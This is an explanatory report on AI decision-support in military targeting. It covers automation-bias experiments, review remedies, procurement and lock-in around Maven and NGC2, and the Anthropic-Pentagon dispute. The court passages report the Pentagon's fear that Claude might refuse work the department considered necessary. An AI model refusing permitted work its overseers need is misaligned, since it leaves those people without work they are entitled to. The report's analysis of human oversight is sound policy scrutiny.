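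When the AI advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to it (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent), compared with 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3 percent). The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

This is good evidence that future officers do not simply obey a machine. Kahn and colleagues think military education and AI training may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did and were much better at the practice task. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the two groups could differ in other ways.

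The cadets also responded sensibly to what they were told about how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the experimenters described it as extensively trained and tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them.

The paper's result on algorithm aversion is less convincing. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and concludes that this was far more common than accepting bad advice. But it defines following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who was already right and kept that answer when the software agreed seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

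The number of trials supports this interpretation. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about four in nine of those rounds, roughly 524 in total, would have included AI advice. The paper analyses 516 trials, far more than if it had excluded those in which the software and the cadet agreed. The 44.4 percent figure is therefore not a reliable measure of distrust.

#### Approving strikes

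An Israeli study came closer to the work of a targeting headquarters. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a detailed replica of a real military decision-support system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of civilian harm.

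Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants in one study approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky does not give the size of the difference and stresses that a single study has clear limits.

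The result matters because it contradicts the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But the experiment compares trust in software with trust in people, and participants may have trusted both too much. A lower approval rate doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions, because a reviewer might reject good recommendations along with bad ones. People may also take more care in an experiment than they would during a wartime night shift.

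#### Deciding whether to shoot

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested what happens when people can see the target for themselves. In 2024 they showed trainee Australian officers video of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Each clip had a correct computer-vision-style label, a wrong one or none. In the first round 54 trainees saw clear images, and in the second 27 different trainees saw darker, blurred ones.

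The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. What the person in the clip was carrying often mattered much more. In one set of clear clips, when the label was wrong, the estimated chance of a correct decision was about 94 percent if a person in military clothing held a rifle, but 32 percent if the same person held an oddly shaped camera.

The samples were too small to rule out an important effect. In the blurred version of the rifle scene, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label, but the difference was not significant. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit their main conclusion to simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. A reviewer at headquarters often has only the data on the screen, so the conclusion may not apply to that reviewer.

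#### What happens after hundreds of correct answers

Each person in the aircraft and shooting experiments made ten or twelve decisions. A reviewer in a war may make hundreds, and most may be routine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone whose detector has been right 300 times in a row may therefore be badly prepared for its next mistake. The low error rate among cadets is encouraging, but it is a poor estimate of how often people would make errors after months with a reliable platform.

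### Comparing the remedies

Designers and commanders can try to improve a review in several ways, each of which can fail.

| Remedy | What changes for the reviewer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Show sources and their age | The original image and its date appear beside the label | The reviewer has no time to open them |
| Require a reason for approval | The reviewer must state what evidence supports the strike | Staff paste the same sentence every time |
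| Hide the recommendation at first | The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the software's | The reviewer guesses that the software flagged the object |
| Use a separate review team | People outside the targeting cell check the case | Both teams use the same faulty record |
| Limit the tempo | New targets wait until reviewers have time | Commanders suspend the limit when they are busiest |

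Showing sources has the most direct experimental support in a military setting. *Black Box Warfare* found that features explaining the AI's output reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation, but it is less clear that they led people to reject more bad recommendations. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues summarise, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's answer and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much effort can increase misplaced trust.

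A platform should therefore put evidence ahead of explanation. A reviewer learns much less from "Vehicle shape matches launcher" than from the picture itself with a note that it is six hours old. The display should also show whether a person or a program produced each finding, which the Israeli intelligence reports described by the NZ Herald did not do. The Minab school strike shows why the age of a record should be prominent. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests adding the detector's past performance in similar conditions, such as its error rate in farming districts.

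Hiding the recommendation at first could help, because a person who has already written "combine harvester" has a reason to question the label "launcher". In both aircraft experiments, everyone answered before receiving advice. But neither included a group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much the order helped. They may also underestimate automation bias on a platform such as Maven, where the yellow box is already on the screen when a person looks. A headquarters could mix in some objects that the software did not flag, to stop reviewers assuming that every image contains a target.

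This method takes longer because the reviewer has to examine the evidence without a shortcut. It makes most sense for confirming identity in planned strikes. It would be a poor choice against an incoming missile, or for searching thousands of hours of video, where the software's main purpose is to show people where to look.

None of the experiments described here tested requiring reviewers to give a reason or using a separate review team. Requiring a reason should at least leave a useful record for investigators, especially if the reviewer has to link it to a particular image or report. The rule needs to apply to approvals, because requiring an explanation only for refusals makes approving a strike the easier choice.

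A separate team is less likely to repeat the first team's mistakes if its members use different evidence and do not answer to the officer who wants the strike. This is the most expensive remedy, because it needs more trained people. A small force could reserve it for strikes on homes, people and sites that civilians normally use, where mistakes are hardest to see and most likely to kill civilians.

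Some indirect evidence supports limiting the tempo. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, which combined tighter time limits with less visible aircraft. The result doesn't isolate the effect of time, but it fits the concern that people rely more on software when they are under pressure and unsure of what they see.

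A practical limit on new targets would be based on the staff time available for review. If careful review takes 90 minutes of staff time per target, 20 people in two shifts should receive no more than 160 new targets a day. The rest would wait, and the platform would show the most urgent cases first. The limit needs an exception for immediate threats, because a launcher left in the queue may fire on a town. The exception should be narrow and each use recorded, or every target will soon be classified as urgent.

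Shereshevsky gives another reason to limit the tempo, even if every target is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and attack everything they were allowed to. Software that produces many more targets removes part of this last limit, and could therefore lead to much greater destruction.

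Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that a high-value target would be hard to define, and that the rule might encourage an enemy to hide more of its forces among civilians. It is also unclear whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause less destruction without the software. The argument still bears on what a reviewer's job should include, because a reviewer who may object only to unlawful strikes cannot question whether a lawful one is worth carrying out.

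## Buying the platform

A reviewer can see how old a photograph is, or who relabelled a truck, only if the platform has features that show this. The buyer's best chance to insist on those features is before signing the contract, because afterwards the supplier owes only what the contract lists, and the military may soon depend on the platform too heavily to give it up.

### Contract forms and later control

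US military platforms often begin as prototypes under an other transaction agreement, a contract that is exempt from most federal procurement rules. Their main appeal is speed. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that these agreements and online marketplaces had cut the time to choose a supplier "from months to single-digit days". Edwards reported that companies on one marketplace, Tradewinds, can compete with short videos instead of long written proposals.

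The standard clauses on intellectual property do not apply automatically to these agreements, so the military gets only the rights it negotiates. If companies competed for the prototype and the winner completed it successfully, the law lets the military give that company the production contract without a second competition. A buyer who puts off asking for audit logs may therefore have to negotiate for them when no other company is competing for the contract.

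Stanley also said that about 90 percent of the terms in government agreements are standard, and that the Pentagon is testing AI to draft the routine wording. This makes sense if lawyers use the time saved to work on the other 10 percent, which would probably include any clause about approval points.

The Software Acquisition Pathway is the Pentagon's main procedure for managing software programmes. It has two phases, described in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026). A programme first writes its plans for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software, then develops and releases it in short cycles. The pathway gives a senior official a formal chance to stop a weak plan before development begins. Programmes must still negotiate their rights with each supplier, because the pathway is not a type of contract.

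With software as a service, the military pays for access to the platform while the supplier maintains and updates it. The military gets improvements quickly and doesn't need to employ hundreds of programmers, but the supplier usually keeps the code and decides what goes into each update. Unless the contract gives the military a veto, a new version could change how the platform ranks targets before the military has tested it.

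An enterprise agreement sets prices and terms for a whole organisation, whose units then place orders under it. The agreement can secure discounts and protect every user with one strong clause on record-keeping, but any weak clause also applies to them all. The announced terms can also be misleading. The U.S. Marine Corps (2025) announced that its first enterprise licence for the Maven Smart System gave all Marines access, but according to Terrill, the licence covered only certain commands and one secret-level network until October 2026.

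A program of record has formal approval, its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Congress can question or cut that line, which makes oversight easier. But it also becomes harder to cancel the program over time, because the armed services build training, staffing and maintenance around it.

### Maven's contracts

Maven has passed through most of these forms. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to move the Maven Smart System from prototype to production. The first order was for $153 million of software licences, according to Defense Daily. Palantir also agreed to integrate other companies' AI, Albon reported.

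A year later the Pentagon added $795 million for more licences, as Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System* (2025) reported. This raised the ceiling on what the Pentagon may order through May 2029 to $1.275 billion, usually rounded to $1.3 billion. The ceiling does not show how much the Pentagon has spent. According to CSIS, however, the ceiling that passed $1 billion belonged to a contract for the wider Maven programme, and work on the Maven Smart System joined that contract in the autumn of 2025. An auditor would need the individual orders to work out what the targeting platform has cost.

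The Army signed a much larger deal with Palantir in the summer of 2025, an enterprise agreement that combined 75 existing contracts. It is worth up to $10 billion and can run for up to ten years. It covers data and software for many purposes, so its value is not a measure of spending on targeting.

#### The March 2026 memo

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), he wanted stable funding for a system that every combatant command already used. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the almost two dozen instructions in his memo.

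Feinberg moved oversight of the Maven Smart System to the Pentagon's AI office and made the under secretary for research responsible for accepting the system's security risks. All contracts for the system were to move onto the Army's existing enterprise agreement, almost certainly the $10 billion one. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, the Army will also handle future contracts with Palantir.

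This arrangement could save money, but it separates the people who run the programme from those who manage the contract. If operators find that the platform fails to log changes to a target's label, the AI office has to recognise the problem and the Army has to make Palantir fix it. The two offices need a written agreement on who acts and how quickly.

Opinions of the memo were mixed. Emelia Probasco, who wrote the Georgetown study of Maven's development, told DefenseScoop that the new status would prompt the services to organise training and maintenance. But she thought Maven had grown so fast because it had little structure, and worried that formal status might stifle innovation. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official warned that making Maven the platform for all command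 and control would "lock them in for a decade". The official did support putting one manager in charge, because accountability had been missing.

Formal status is probably an improvement, since a system that helps select thousands of targets should have a visible budget and someone responsible for it. That status would have done more good before so many headquarters depended on the platform.

#### Where the programme stands now

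The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed publicly that it met the September deadline. Feinberg had allowed the research under secretary's office to adjust the timetable if a task would harm delivery to users, so a delay would not necessarily break his order. Use of the platform has continued to expand.

Official descriptions of who owns the Maven Smart System are confusing. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, quotes an October message that calls it a "government-owned, contractor-operated, commercial software platform" with department-owned data and interfaces. Stanley has called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". Both descriptions could be accurate if the Pentagon owns the data and the installed system but licenses the software. "Government-owned" therefore does not necessarily mean that the Pentagon could give the code to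 another company.

The budget for fiscal 2027 is also unsettled. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management platform, according to CSIS. This combined figure exceeds Maven's whole ceiling through 2029, but it doesn't show Maven's share. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) found in August that both chambers were preparing stopgap funding and expected to postpone full-year decisions well past the start of the fiscal year on 1 October.

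### NGC2's contracts

The Army divided the work on NGC2, its new command system, among several companies. In July 2025 it gave a team led by Anduril a $99.6 million prototype agreement. Lockheed Martin built a parallel version, so the Army could compare two working designs before it chose Anduril for the common data layer.

Military Times (2026) reported that the Army awarded Anduril $162.8 million on 30 September to extend that layer to I Corps, with options that could raise the total to $1.8 billion over five years. The Army also awarded nine other companies a combined $93.6 million to build applications over one year, an average of $10.4 million each. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) lists General Dynamics Mission Systems, Onebrief and Rune Technologies among the nine.

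This largely keeps the Army from depending on one supplier for applications. But all nine companies' products will run on a foundation that Anduril, Palantir, Raft and Striveworks built with the Army, and Anduril's part of it, Lattice, is proprietary. The Army has therefore moved its dependence to the data layer, where a change of supplier would affect every application.

The options give the Army some bargaining power, because the initial award is only about 9 percent of the possible total. That power will shrink as more units adopt the system. Lawrence reported that III Armored Corps in Texas had already begun replacing its older network by September. Lockheed's version of the data layer, meanwhile, will become outdated if nobody maintains it. The Army could protect its position by paying another company to keep a basic alternative working and checking each year that several applications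 can run on it.

The Pentagon also depends on Palantir more than a programme-by-programme count of suppliers shows. The company provides Maven, helped build NGC2's foundation and supplies other Army data systems. In September it won a $48.1 million contract for ammunition-management software to replace nine older systems. Military Times' *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (2026) reported that Palantir beat its competitors in a three-phase selection that took six weeks. The contest was open, but the Army judged companies partly on how well they could combine data from older systems, which gives an advantage to a company that already works with much of the Army's data.

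### Where lock-in comes from

Lock-in means that leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays even when dissatisfied. On a command platform, much of this lock-in comes from the data model. The military can own every record about the warehouse and still have trouble moving to another product. A list of vehicles and buildings is easy to export, but the new platform also needs the links between them, the rules about who may change them, and the history of each change. Without that history, an investigator might not be able to find out who first marked a harvester as a launcher.

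An interface is a connection through which programs exchange data. If only the supplier knows how it works, only the supplier can repair it or connect a new sensor. Open interfaces help if the contract also stops the supplier from charging rivals a high price to use them.

Intellectual property law can prevent the military from hiring someone else to fix the software. Congress is considering changes in the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The Senate committee's version would give the Pentagon "government-purpose rights" by default, which generally let it share technical data and software with other contractors for government work. But Defense Daily reports that the provision covers noncommercial products. The October message describes Maven as commercial, so the change might do little for the Pentagon's best-known AI platform.

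The House committee advanced its own right-to-repair proposal over the objections of several industry associations. Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026) quotes a member who preferred the chairman's narrower reforms because of concerns about companies' intellectual property rights. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the proposal would not strip companies of those rights. Companies have a fair claim to protect software they paid to develop. The military could meet most of its needs without handing the product to competitors if it had the right to inspect the code in confidence and to have another firm repair it if the supplier can't or won't.

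Classified work adds further delays. A new supplier needs engineers with security clearances, and its software needs an authority to operate, the formal permission to run on a military network. Stanley said this permission can take up to 18 months and that the Pentagon is trying to speed up the process.

Users also become attached to a platform as they learn its screens, build their own tools on it and forget the old procedures. Maven has replaced several older data-analysis tools, so a command that gave it up might have nothing to go back to.

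Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. As a rough estimate, if reconnecting each one to a new platform took an engineer three weeks, the work would take 537 weeks in total, or about six months for a team of 20. Retraining each of Maven's 100,000 users for one day would take about 435 years of working time, at 230 working days a year. Security approval, at the slow end of Stanley's range, would take three times as long as the team's reconnection work.

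The Pentagon has already experienced lock-in with the language model inside Maven. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI supplier and could not easily enable others in its classified systems. Palantir says its software can work with many models. That flexibility reduces dependence on model companies but not on Palantir.

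Some lock-in is acceptable in exchange for a system that everyone shares, and switching suppliers during a war could be dangerous. Lock-in becomes harmful when the buyer can no longer insist on changes. A supplier that knows its customer cannot leave has little reason to add a missing warning to the approval screen.

### State ownership and allied purchases

Of the countries discussed here, Ukraine has the most control over its platform, because its defence ministry owns and develops Delta. Ukraine can change an approval screen without negotiating with a supplier, and can offer the software to Germany on its own terms. But Delta has taken ten years to reach its present form, so a country starting from nothing today would probably need years to build something comparable.

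NATO prioritised speed when it bought a version of Maven for its top military headquarters in March 2025, completing the procurement in six months. The system reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, about 15 months after the purchase.

The price is unclear. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) says that one outlet reported a tender worth 480 million euros, while another said neither side had disclosed the value. The Pentagon's 2024 ceiling was 480 million dollars, so the reported figure may be a mix-up of the two.

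Poland also plans to buy Maven, under a programme called Saturn. The Polish armed forces will keep full control of their data, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*. That control protects Poland's secrets, but it doesn't by itself give Poland a say in how the software ranks strikes or what the next update changes.

Germany and France have so far declined to adopt Maven for their own forces, partly because they do not want to depend on a US company. Thomas Daum, the vice admiral who leads Germany's cyber command, said giving industry staff access to national datasets was "out of the question". France has developed its own service, Arcadia. But both countries belong to NATO, so their officers at its headquarters may still work with Maven.

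Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, tried to answer these concerns in October. He said that neither Palantir nor the US government could switch off a customer's system. He also said that customers decide whether Palantir employees help to run it, and that any who do must be citizens of the customer's country with the right clearance. If a customer can operate the platform alone, that answers Daum's objection about access.

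Mosley's assurance does not settle the wider question of dependence. Without Palantir's support, a European headquarters might keep its current version running but gradually lose security fixes, new sensor connections and updated AI models. The US government could pressure an ally by restricting that support, even without a hidden switch. Buyers could test the assurance by running the platform for a month without Palantir's help or any connection to the United States.

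A dispute over satellite internet made the issue more urgent. Ukraine said in October that terminals for Starshield, the military service based on Starlink, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that this hampered drones that intercept Russian attacks. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because President Trump had demanded that Ukraine stop striking Russian refineries. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US military and ultimately the president decided any limits. Trump denied responsibility and said he didn't think Musk was responsible either.

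That dispute also shows the limits of state ownership. Delta belongs to Ukraine, but its frontline users rely on Starlink. A government that wants independence has to consider satellites, cloud servers and AI models as well as the platform.

For a country with few military software engineers, buying a finished product with strong exit rights is more realistic than building one. Germany's plan to adapt Delta could be a good compromise between buying and building, since Germany would start with proven software and gain the right to change it.

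### The gap in the Software Acquisition Pathway

A country that follows its own procurement rules can still leave human oversight out of its plans. Lugo and Davis looked for such gaps in US policy by following two invented programmes through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway. One used AI to combine images, radar and intercepted signals, then recommend targets to a person. The other was a conventional tool for planning fuel-efficient flights. Comparing the two helped separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the pathway.

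A review of about 20 policy documents assessed whether they gave programme staff clear instructions on five subjects. For the targeting system, only the instructions on testing were rated "explicit", the top rating. Those on data rights, cybersecurity and traceability, long-term maintenance, and human oversight were rated "partial".

Lugo and Davis found plenty of general guidance on human oversight, including the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. But the pathway doesn't require a document dedicated to oversight. It also has no fixed checkpoint before development begins where someone must verify that operators will be able to supervise, override or disengage the system. A programme could therefore complete the required planning without specifying how a reviewer would reject a target.

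The other gaps would weaken oversight later. The policies do not clearly require a record linking each release to its data, model, code and settings. Without one, if the software labelled a harvester as a launcher, investigators might be unable to tell whether the cause was a programming fault, poisoned data or a compromised model. The pathway also does not clearly set out when a model must be retrained or approved again, so staff might treat a major change as a routine update.

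One person, with experience in defence acquisition, assigned all the study's ratings, and the programmes were invented. The study shows what the written rules allow a programme to omit, but not what Maven's or NGC2's managers omitted. Those managers may well have added safeguards that the rules do not require.

Lugo and Davis recommend creating a branch of the pathway for AI and requiring its planning documents to cover human oversight. This would be a clear improvement, particularly if an official had to see a reviewer successfully refuse a target in a demonstration before approving the plan. The branch might not cover every platform. Lugo and Davis note that the Pentagon also obtains AI through large commercial licences, and a buyer using one would need to write the same requirements into the contract.

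### Clauses that would make oversight enforceable

The clauses below replace phrases such as "meaningful human control" with things that a buyer can check.

| Clause | What the supplier must do | How the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval points | Deliver the platform with the required approvals switched on, and let only named officials change them | Try to change one from an ordinary account |
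| Logs | Record every edit, recommendation and approval in files that the military owns | Reconstruct an old decision without the supplier's help |
| Evidence | Show the source and age of each item, and whether a person or program produced it | Inspect a random sample of target nominations |
| Release records | Link each version to its data, model, code and settings | Ask the supplier to restore an earlier version |
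| Updates | Wait for the military to test any change that affects targeting | Compare release dates with test approvals |
| Outside access | Let government testers and auditors examine the system and report to legislators | Ask them whether the supplier refused any request |
| Data export | Hand over records, links, permissions and history in a documented format | Load them into another company's product every year |
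| Interfaces | Publish them and let other suppliers connect on fair terms | Have a rival connect a sensor |
| Investigations | Preserve records and make staff available after a suspected wrongful strike | Hold a drill with a deadline |
| Exit | Keep the software running and help a successor take over for at least 18 months | Agree the price before signing |

The 18-month exit period is as long as the slowest security approval that Stanley described. A shorter period could leave a headquarters without a working platform while it waited for permission to use the new one.

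Each clause also needs a penalty that the buyer would use. A commander is unlikely to shut down a platform during a war over incomplete logs. The contract could instead let the military withhold part of a payment, stop adding users, or disable a single function, such as automatic target nomination, while keeping the map available. Withholding 5 percent of an order as large as Maven's first would cost the supplier $7.65 million.

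Suppliers will charge for some of these obligations, and small companies may struggle to meet them all. A buyer could relax the terms for an application that only tracks spare parts, but software that nominates targets or ranks strikes should have to meet every obligation.

Even a strong contract binds only the supplier. If a general orders the approval points switched off, a company that complies may not have broken the contract. The military's own orders therefore have to state who may make that change and require that it be reported to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general.

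## Setting limits on use: governments and AI companies

A contract can also limit how the customer uses a product. In early 2026 Anthropic, whose language model Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not let a supplier restrict any lawful use, and ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude.

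### How a model gets onto a classified network

Palantir connects Maven to language models that other companies make. Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of models, but Maven runs on classified networks, where few models have had permission to operate. According to CSIS, Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to get that permission, through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024.

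The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's role as a supplier to the Pentagon. Anthropic trains a version of Claude, called Claude Gov, for national security customers and delivers it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it on prompts that imitate real work, without Anthropic's supervision. Once the model is running, it stays the same, and Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. An improved version has to go through the tests again. Anthropic also needed a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, which took 18 months of vetting.

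A model is hard to replace partly because the new one needs permission to run on the network, and partly because somebody has to check each existing prompt again. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that Maven used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A different model may respond differently to the same prompt. For example, an instruction that reliably made Claude mention the age of a photograph might not work on its successor.

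Users had also grown attached to Claude. One contractor complained that xAI's Grok model often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

### From the contract to the blacklist

In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for defence work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

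That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the military use a product for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier objects to.

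*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable. He acknowledged that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve the models' reliability.

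Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. His limit therefore did not cover Maven's ordinary work, in which a person approves each strike, even when Claude had helped identify the target. Sources told the BBC that Claude did help identify targets, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*.

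Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential in the second.

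On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. A source told Axios that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal at that moment (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' data, including financial records bought from data brokers.

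The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and US forces used Claude through Maven in the campaign. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. The first law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but backed away when the evidence showed that the company had no access to deployed models. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First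 Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, as the company had argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) on the day of his announcement. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the war, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good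 intentions but held that this law does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

The rulings disagree less about the technology than they seem to. Lin's ruling emphasised that Anthropic has no control over a model after delivery. But Anthropic has a great deal of control before then. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for the appeals court that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. Every company that trains its own model has that kind of influence, so the Pentagon could try the same argument against any supplier whose model sometimes refuses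 a task.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

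The request still appears to be pending as of early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

### Which models Maven uses now

Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago", as had about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael was defending his own department's decision, and he gave no test results and did not say which versions Maven runs.

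On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, 220 days after Trump's order and about 40 days after his deadline. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Both accounts could be true if staff were using Claude only for the 10 percent of work that had not yet moved, but exactly when Claude left Maven is unclear.

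If Michael's account is right, the change took much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had predicted. The Pentagon may have sped up its approvals or checked the new models less thoroughly, and a legislator should ask which happened.

Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants*). These agreements give the Pentagon more choice, but Maven does not necessarily use every company's models. Michael did not include Google's Gemini, for example, when he named models used in Maven.

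### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI is the only one of the three main model suppliers, the others being Google and SpaceX, to have published a substantial part of its terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the day after Trump's order, quotes a clause that allows "all lawful purposes". It then lists some limits:

| Subject | What OpenAI's published terms provide | What they leave open |
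|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve every strike |
| Surveillance | No deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially bought data | Data about Americans that the military collects unintentionally |
| Intelligence agencies | Pentagon agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement | What a later agreement might allow |
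| Deployment | The model runs only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI controls | What Maven does with the model's answers |
| Staff | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with clearances take part | What they may see or stop |

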